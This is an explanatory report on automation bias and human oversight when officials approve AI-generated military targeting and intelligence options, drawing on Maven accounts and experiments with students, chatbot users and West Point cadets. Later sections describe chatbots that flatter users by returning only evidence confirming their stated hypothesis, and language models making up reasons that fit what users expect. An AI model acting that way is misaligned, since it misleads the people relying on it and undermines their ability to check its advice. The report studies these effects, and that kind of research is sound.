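# Human Agency and Automation Bias When Officials Choose from AI-Generated Military and Intelligence Options

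## What does it mean to choose from AI-generated options?

Armed forces and intelligence services collect far more surveillance data than their staffs can look at. They increasingly use artificial intelligence to turn that data into proposals, such as a vehicle to strike, an aircraft that could strike it, a plan for the next two days, or a paragraph on what the enemy intends. A human official then accepts the proposal, rejects it or picks a different one. Software that analyses data and proposes options or assessments for a human to accept or reject is called a decision-support system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use much the same definition in *What is Human in Judgment?* and write that most military systems of this kind are still in research and development. Those already in use include Ukraine's Delta, the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System,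 on which US forces reportedly relied heavily in the 2026 war against Iran.

A nomination is a person, object or place that a person or program has proposed as a target but nobody has yet approved. The approver is the official who accepts, rejects or chooses among the options. The approver chooses from a shortlist, which is the set of options left after the system has discarded the others or ranked them lower. Approvers can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting such advice even when it is at least as reliable as the alternative.

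When critics ask who is deciding, institutions point to the person who approves. Palantir, the American company behind the Maven Smart System, says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Even if this is true, an official may have the power to refuse but lack the time or information to use it.

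### In the loop, on the loop

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. In Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that a human decides whether to act on a recommendation, whereas an autonomous weapon automates that decision.

Engineers and officials describe the arrangements by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine doesn't act until a human approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, has a setting in which it fires by itself. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) notes that crews may enable that setting only under strict conditions. A sailor who stands by to cut it off is on the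 loop. If the human does nothing, an attack goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop.

Both labels describe a person's position in the decision process, regardless of how carefully they decide. Someone who taps "approve" every few seconds without reading is as much in the loop as someone who spends a day on the file. Diplomats and lawyers therefore debate a more demanding idea, meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be accountable for it.

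The difference between the two kinds of system can also be slight. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of Palantir's platform allow automation up to the point where a human approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved the target and passed on the targeting information over a phone or tablet link. Such a system still counts as decision support, but only because a human approves the target.

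### One nomination, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a building at the edge of a town. The building may be an insurgent weapons cache or a general store that only civilians visit (an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for targeting, describes the steps people take between filming a building and bombing it, and public accounts of the Maven Smart System describe the software. The process described here combines these sources and may not exactly match that of any real targeting cell. Staffs often run several steps at once.

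Collection comes first, with drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals all feeding one platform. In 2024, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Humans set the collection priorities but see very little of what comes back. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

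A computer-vision model then searches the video, using what it has learned from example pictures to recognise kinds of object. When it finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around the object on the analyst's screen, and the analyst can confirm or correct the label. If the possible target is a person, a system may produce a score instead of a box, as journalists have reported of Lavender. In both cases, the analyst's attention goes to what the software flagged, and an object that the model missed has no box around it.

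Ranking puts the flagged items in order and pairs them with means of attack. The commander sets the priorities, but a program can apply them. Maven includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons for a given strike. The approver sees the ranking but may not see the weights that produced it. On a map, the user selects the building and compares the available weapons by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. None of these factors helps the user determine whether the building is a shop. The interface also includes information on civilian populations, so a user who looks may find some of the relevant evidence there.

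Meanwhile staff open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, plans and legal notes on the building. Intelligence agencies may then carry out target vetting, an optional check that the information behind the nomination is accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies give an unfavourable answer.

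Vetting could therefore miss the building at the edge of town. If the software and the first analyst both mistook it for an ordinary arms cache, nobody has an obvious reason to send it for vetting, even though vetting exists to catch that kind of error. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted a warning in the Pentagon's target-development manual that careless work can, in extreme cases, do the country strategic harm.

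Next a board checks the nomination against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and military lawyers advise. Three legal rules carry most of the weight:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
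- Precautions: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Software can help compare coordinates with that list and model weapon effects, and trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, nobody may rely on a mechanical or numerical process alone to decide on a strike that risks civilian lives.

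By the time the building reaches the approver, it is an entry on a prioritised list or, if it was found during the day's operations, a single urgent request. Staff have condensed the folder into a brief, so the approver is reading a summary of a file about a detection, several steps removed from the original film. Even before AI, commanders chose from lists that other people drew up. Staff officers can be wrong too, but a commander can ask them why the building is on the list. After approval, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects through the surveillance feeds.

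### Four forms of choice

What the approver has in front of them varies, and so does what is left for them to decide.

An approver who is shown one proposal can accept it, veto it or ask for more. The veto may matter a lot if they know the area or notice something odd in the picture. But they have nothing to compare the proposal with. They cannot tell from the screen whether the building was the best of four hundred candidates or the only one the system found, and someone else had already decided to look for buildings of that kind.

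Choosing from a shortlist feels freer than approving a single recommendation, and in one way it is, because the approver can compare options. But comparing them helps only if they differ in the respect that matters. If five nominations all rely on the same out-of-date map, any of them could lead to the same mistake. The approver can still reject every option, provided the interface and the commander's expectations allow it.

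Courses of action are whole plans that specify who moves where, with what, and in which order. Software that ranks them leaves the human to judge which risks are worth taking for which ends, but the ranking already reflects one such judgment. Probasco and colleagues point out that predictions from physics, such as where a missile will land, are much more reliable than predictions of what people will do, and that researchers have adequately validated few non-physical military models. A ranking may combine a fuel calculation and a guess about the enemy's reaction into one score, and the approver would have to separate them to know how much to trust the score.

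A drafted assessment looks least like a choice. The software writes a paragraph on what a set of reports means, and an official accepts, edits or rejects it. The draft does not present rival readings of the evidence as options, so the official has to supply them from their own knowledge. Probasco and colleagues think the tool's suitability therefore depends on who reads its output. A tool that summarises reports may suit a trained intelligence officer, but they would not give it to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot a missing indicator or an invented fact. They also warn that language models can make up reasons for a recommendation, and that these tend to fit what the user expects. Asking a model to explain its recommendation is therefore a weaker check than it sounds.

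In practice, the four forms of choice affect one another. For example, someone accepts a drafted assessment that a militia is using a certain district. The assessment affects what the sensors are set to detect, and a week later an approver accepts or rejects a building there as a target. That decision rests partly on the earlier acceptance, which the approver may never learn about.

### The Maven Smart System

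The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with labelling drone imagery. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Maven Smart System is the project's software platform, which Probasco (2024) classes as a decision-support system in *Building the Tech Coalition*. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers that it had about 80,000 roughly a year later, based on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

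Much of Maven's appeal is that it puts everything on one screen. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Staff moved detections by hand from one program to another. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports the Pentagon AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Most of the older work was surely waste, but some of it must have meant that another person handled a detection before anyone could fire at it. Using a single screen removes those steps along with the waste.

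The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She found that with Maven and roughly 20 staff, the corps could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, as the most efficient in American military history.

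The comparison is between an exercise, which ends with live rounds fired at practice targets, and a real war. It concerns efficiency, which is how the corps's commander judged the project, and the published version doesn't report the rate at which either cell caught bad nominations. It is therefore good evidence that twenty people with Maven can process as many targets as the wartime cell, but it doesn't show how well they check those targets. Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target.

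Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came to Maven later, through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks through the platform. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, one of the resulting tools analyses documents that users upload, another provides interactive assistants, and a third lets users build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described language models helping analysts to interpret an adversary's intent, develop possible courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. These uses change the kind of choice people make as well as the speed. Computer vision marks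 objects for a human to confirm, while a language model can draft an interpretation of the situation and a plan based on it.

The model can also change while the interface stays the same. Early in 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Palantir then had to remove Claude from Maven, and Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* described prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude. Stan's (2026) *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* reports that by October 2026 Palantir's technology chief was saying that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others had replaced Claude with no operational impact. Even if that is true, an approver who had learned where one model tends to make mistakes would have to learn this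 again for its replacement.

In the same interview, Sankar rejected the idea that AI picks the targets and described targeting as a process. He said that planning a thousand strikes for a single day once took fifty people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that is a drop from about four hours of human work per strike to about fourteen seconds. These are a vendor's figures, and vetting and legal review may well happen outside those four hours. Still, fourteen seconds is enough for the person with the final say to read a line on a list and agree to it, but hardly enough to find out how it got there.

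## Why do people defer to machine advice, and how is that measured?

Someone with fourteen seconds per decision has little choice but to trust the list, but people also follow bad machine advice when they have the time and information to reject it. Psychologists began to measure this in flight simulators in the 1990s, when computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in airliners. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the computers removed some human errors and created others.

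Researchers have studied two kinds of automation bias error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite other evidence, as when an approver accepts a shop as a target because the software wrongly labelled it a weapons cache. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a vehicle because the vision model drew no box around it.

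### The flight-simulator studies

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment on 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over the eight flights. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

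Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen throughout. Only one aided student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. They gained more on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly than they lost on the other 12. The experiment shows that a tool can raise the average score while causing errors that people working alone hardly ever make. Whether such a tool is worth using depends on how serious those errors are.

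*Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) said the student results should cause alarm about cockpit design. The students were not pilots, but in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran simulator flights with professional pilots of aircraft with screen-based instruments. Skitka reports that the problem also persisted in a NASA simulator study of two-pilot crews.

### Why people stop checking

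The simplest explanation is that people defer to save effort, since agreeing with a machine takes much less work than checking it. Mosier and colleagues describe the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a shortcut people use instead of looking for themselves. But Skitka's students who had the aid rated the task as just as hard as those without it did, reported just as much effort, and were no better at tracking the target. If the aid did save them effort, they didn't notice the saving or put it into anything the experiment measured.

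Reduced monitoring explains the omission errors better. Someone who expects an alarm stops scanning for the problems it would signal, and may look directly at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

People may also believe that the machine knows more than they do. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they thought the aid made their responses more accurate. As a group, they underestimated the reliability of its instructions, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of the wrong instructions. Apparently a person can regard a machine as fallible in general and still believe it about a particular gauge. The general opinion had some influence, though, since students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of them.

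*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a much more serious example of misplaced belief, involving software that wasn't AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution for embezzlement of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them had stolen money than that the software was faulty.

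Diffused responsibility is the feeling that the job belongs partly to someone or something else. In Skitka's experiment, it had the strongest link with commission errors. Making these errors had a correlation of 0.66 with agreeing that the aid let the student "off-load responsibility". That figure comes from 39 people who answered the questions after the flights, so some may have been rationalizing their mistakes.

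Adding a second person may not prevent these errors. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. People often try less hard in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. However, the co-pilots in this experiment also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they were hardly free to watch the gauges. Real reviewers have other work too, so the result is still a reason to doubt that everyone who signs a target folder has checked it.

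The direct evidence that time pressure makes people defer more to machine advice is weaker than one would expect, as recent experiments with chatbots show. Hurried people would be expected to defer more because checking is the step they can most easily skip.

None of these mechanisms makes deference inevitable, and people can also rely too little on machine advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) summarises earlier findings that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake (algorithm aversion), but prefer algorithmic to human judgment in structured tasks. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, stress that automation bias and algorithm aversion are not two ends of one scale. Someone with a strong automation bias will show little aversion, but someone without the bias isn't necessarily averse and may simply be using the advice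 well. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which may be one reason wrongly ignoring a machine gets less attention than wrongly obeying it.

### Three measures and an invented example

Researchers can measure how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. They need both rates because an approver who accepts every nomination never rejects a good one but also passes every bad one, while rejecting everything produces the opposite errors. Calibrated reliance means keeping both rates as low as the available evidence allows.

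When the advice is a number, such as a probability, researchers can also measure how far it moves a person:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a building is a weapons cache at 40 per cent, then sees the software's estimate of 80 per cent and settles on 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.75, so the analyst has moved three quarters of the way towards the software's estimate. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it entirely.

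Whether a weight of 0.75 shows bias depends on how accurate the software is compared with the analyst. The weight may be too low if the software is far more accurate, and it is much too high if its advice is no better than a guess. The measure also requires an estimate made before the person sees the advice, which an approver who receives a finished nomination may never have formed.

The two error rates are easier to apply to targeting, and an example with invented numbers shows how much they matter. A system makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each reject 5 per cent of the 900 correct nominations, so each approves 855. One reviewer spends 20 seconds on each nomination and approves 70 of the 100 wrong ones, while the other spends ten minutes on each and approves 20.

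| | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations approved | 70 | 20 |
| Right nominations approved | 855 | 855 |
| All approvals | 925 | 875 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 7.6% | 2.3% |
| Time for 1,000 nominations | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |

If every nomination were approved unread, 10 per cent of approvals would be wrong, so even the hurried reviewer prevents some errors. But the two reviewers have similar approval rates, 92.5 and 87.5 per cent. Someone outside the targeting cell who knew only that humans had rejected about a tenth of the machine's nominations could not tell which reviewer had made the decisions.

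The careful reviewer needs 161 more hours and avoids 50 wrong approvals, or a little over three hours for each one avoided. Twenty-one people could do the careful review in one eight-hour day, which seems like little work for an armed force that is about to drop bombs. The calculation is weak because it assumes that ten minutes would cut the error rate from 70 to 20 per cent. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on the same outdated map that caused the software's error may catch no more mistakes than the hurried one.

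Experimenters can calculate these rates because they know which advice was wrong. A commander in a war often doesn't know, or learns only of the errors that someone else exposes.

### Better software, less careful users

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

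The comparison is between steady and fluctuating accuracy, so part of the effect may come from the steadiness. Someone who has seen a system perform badly has a reason to keep checking it, but someone who has checked two hundred recommendations and found no errors has learned that checking is usually a waste of time.

In the invented example, at ten minutes per nomination, the careful reviewer sees a wrong one every 100 minutes on average. If the software improves until only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer sees one about every 17 hours. If the reviewer then relaxes and approves nine of those ten, that is still fewer wrong approvals than the earlier 20 or 70, so the better software has reduced the harm. But the reviewer now catches only one error in a thousand nominations, so the approval step adds almost nothing to the software's own work.

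People may miss a larger share of a good system's errors, but that doesn't necessarily mean more errors get through in total. The system's track record does become almost the only protection, and an institution that still describes the human as a safeguard is relying on someone who has had little reason to stay alert. This matters most when conditions change, such as when a system that did well in one war is used in another.

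### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

The aid in Skitka's study gave short alerts about gauges, while a language model answers in fluent sentences and gives reasons. Two studies from early 2026 test how people respond to such answers.

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help as often as they liked. Hidden prompts made it give the right answer on about half the questions and the tempting wrong one on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

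In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 per cent. People without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

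The 79.8 per cent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give without help, so some of the people counted as following it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a safer measure, and it is still large even though it includes the questions on which people never opened the chat.

Shaw and Nave call what they observed cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning altogether rather than just making a particular error. They may be right, but their main measure is whether people followed wrong answers, which Skitka would have counted as commission errors. By that measure, someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing also surrendered.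 Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* brought the study into the debate about the Pentagon. The experiments don't show, as the article reported, that users rely on the AI even when they know it is wrong. The third experiment asked for a confidence rating after each answer, and people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. This suggests that most of them couldn't tell the difference. That is arguably worse than knowingly following wrong advice, because an official who knows the advice is wrong can at least be asked why they took it.

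The second experiment gave half of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per question. Those with the limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time, and those without it 74.6 per cent. Gupta (2026) wrote in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that the limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. That figure is in the experiment's paper, but it doesn't mean that hurried people deferred more.

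The time limit changed how well people did when they resisted the chatbot. In the data from all three experiments, it cut correct overrides to 6.2 per cent of the cases in which someone had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. Cases in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong rose to 13.8 per cent, though some of these people may have run out of time. The tripled odds compare following the chatbot with overriding it *correctly*, so they rise when correct overrides become rarer. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

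This difference matters for targeting because rejecting a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle helps only if you then find the right one, whereas an approver who rejects a wrong nomination prevents the strike even without knowing what the building is. If the strike requires human approval, running out of time also prevents it. The experiment suggests that haste leaves people less able to work out the truth for themselves, which would matter a great deal to an analyst who has to correct a drafted assessment. It doesn't establish that shortening a review makes people approve more bad targets.

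### When the machine agrees with the human

The other study, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* by Batista and Griffiths (2026), concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what the user seems to believe. They argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational person without telling them anything false.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Write p(h | d₀) for how strongly a user believes each hypothesis h after seeing some first evidence d₀. The user picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased source would reply with an example from the world as it is. A sycophantic one replies with an example, d₁, of the kind that would occur if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and treats d₁ as independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses that users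 might pick and the examples that they might get back, the result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Users' beliefs don't change on average, because the chatbot's examples follow from those beliefs, which means they add no information about the world. But each user keeps getting examples that fit the one hypothesis they named, and so grows increasingly certain of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, said how confident they were, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "increases by two" and gets 8-10-12 feels confirmed, but that sequence also fits the true rule.

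Among participants who used the default chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Among those given sequences of even numbers chosen regardless of their guess, 29.5 per cent found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Most people in the second group still failed, but they had learned that they didn't know the rule. The default chatbot had much the same effect as one explicitly instructed to confirm the participant's guess.

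The task took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. Batista and Griffiths say that it is abstract and that results might differ for people with strong prior beliefs. The comparison with random sequences was also exploratory, and more people in that group left without giving a final confidence rating. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the experiment, but it assumes that users take the chatbot's examples as a fair sample.

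An intelligence analyst could be in the same position. Suppose they tell a chatbot that they think a convoy is carrying missiles, and ask for relevant reports. It returns five that are accurate and consistent with missiles, and leaves out three that suggest farm machinery. The usual measures would miss this, because the analyst hasn't accepted a false statement or rejected a true one. The weight of advice can't be calculated either, because its denominator is the difference between the advice and the initial estimate, which is zero when the two match.

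### From volunteers to officials

Experiments on soldiers and cadets can partly show how much of this applies to trained officials, who might defer more or less than civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that officers might defer more because they have to act fast, know their own limits on a high-speed battlefield, and often lack the technical training to see where a system will fail. But officers also train for high-stakes decisions and can expect to depend on such tools in combat, so they have a strong incentive to learn to use them properly.

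Higher stakes seem to help people override wrong advice. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. Those participants overrode wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for the others. But they still followed it in more than half the cases, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. An approver has far more at stake than the 20 cents per answer that participants could earn, but gets much worse feedback, because nobody can immediately tell them whether the target was in fact a shop.

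Several other differences in conditions suggest that deference could be stronger in real use. The Wharton chatbot was wrong half the time. A system in service would presumably be wrong far less often, and people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. Participants could also choose not to open the chatbot, whereas an approver starts from the machine's proposal.

Expertise is the main reason to expect better from officials. Among the Wharton participants, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed hard thinking were better at resisting wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more were worse. An officer who knows the district may spot a mistake that no student could. But even a vigilant expert needs reliable information to check the machine against. Skitka's students could have caught every error by looking at gauges that were always right, but an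 approver who reads a summary on a screen may have nothing comparable.

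## Do military personnel over-rely on AI in experiments?

Four recent experiments gave people AI advice on military decisions. None of the three that used cadets or serving personnel found that they deferred heavily to the AI. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians of a similar age. Israeli personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from a human officer than when it came from an AI system. Australian cadets made much the same decisions with or without AI labels on the screen. These results count against the view that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. They are weaker evidence on whether a reviewer in a targeting cell would catch a mistake, because most of the experiments did not measure whether participants caught errors.

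### Nine thousand civilians

The earliest of the four, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), had no military participants. It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

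Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Then they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer.

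The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The experimenters described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing, and they randomly made its recommendation right or wrong. These variations gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no recommendation and could not change their answer.

People in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment switched their answers 23 per cent of the time after getting advice. Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points for AI and 1.6 for human analysts. People switched most often for the human when the advisers were well tested, but more often for the AI when the advisers were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even a half-finished algorithm to do better than a half-trained person.

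Switching isn't always over-reliance, since someone who misidentifies an aircraft and accepts a correction has also switched. It was also reasonable for these participants to take advice from a system described as extensively tested, because they could barely do the task themselves. They averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. The recommendations were wrong about half the time, but participants couldn't have known that from the descriptions.

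### The curve

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. In their theory, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little think they understand it, and those who know a lot have learned its limits. They took the idea from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

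To test this, they scored each participant's background in AI. Familiarity with the topic made up 40% of the score, experience with programming and AI applications another 40%, and a two-question quiz the remaining 20%. Only 25 of about 9,000 people got both quiz questions right.

As predicted, people with middling background scores were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. With familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 per cent to 29, then fell to 22.

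The rise has better support than the fall. If B is the background score, from 0 to 1, and everything else stays the same, the fitted model is

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. The curve peaks at B = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so most of them were on the rising side. The 16 per cent belongs to a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9, where the same formula gives about 19 per cent. That is barely below the 20 per cent at the bottom of the scale. The unadjusted averages also rise and then fall, with a peak nearer the average score of 0.22, so the curve may well be real. There just weren't many participants who knew enough about AI to show where it ends.

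The curve also describes how much advice people took, which could fall without their judgment improving. A smaller analysis comes closer to measuring calibrated reliance. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a wrong answer with switches that spoiled a right one. About half of the switches were corrections among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people tell good advice from bad, although this analysis also included few people with high AI background scores.

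### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn thought the general public was a fair stand-in for the military because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from anyone else. The later study by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. In May 2025, they ran the same experiment on 236 West Point cadets, who will become army officers, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

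| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after any advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switched after human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Switched, adviser well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier pictures | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, adjusted estimate (95% confidence interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) |

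Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians. The summary tables in the same paper give higher switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians. The paper does not explain why these rates are higher, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

The cadets treated AI and human advice almost alike. They responded more to the adviser's testing record, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, which in principle it is, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and an officer who does the same in service has to trust whoever makes the claim.

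Kahn and colleagues counted errors only on the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to find the right answer. The two pairs of figures at the bottom of the table seem to differ because they have different denominators. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The adjusted estimates cover only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, about half of the total, so they are roughly twice as high. On that reading, cadets switched to the AI's answer in about one in twelve of the rounds where it was wrong. The rate must be somewhat higher among cadets who started with the right answer, because those who started with the wrong one couldn't switch to it. The cadets made only 20 such errors in total, so the estimate is rough, but its interval doesn't overlap with the civilians'.

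Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. They conclude that people were more inclined to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, which is probably an overstatement. AI gave advice in eight of every eighteen conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier pictures each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the published total of 516. That total therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. If so, the study counted cadets as averse to algorithms when they kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, so most of the supposed rejections may be of this kind. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't fully separate distrust of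 the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The finding on wrong advice is sounder, but it's unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may be the reason, and say they can't prove it. The groups differed in other ways:

- The civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots were in common use, and the cadets in 2025.
- The civilians lived in nine countries, and the statistical model doesn't adjust for country. It does adjust for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background.
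- Taking part was voluntary. Of the 529 cadets who received an email, 44.6 per cent completed the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total.
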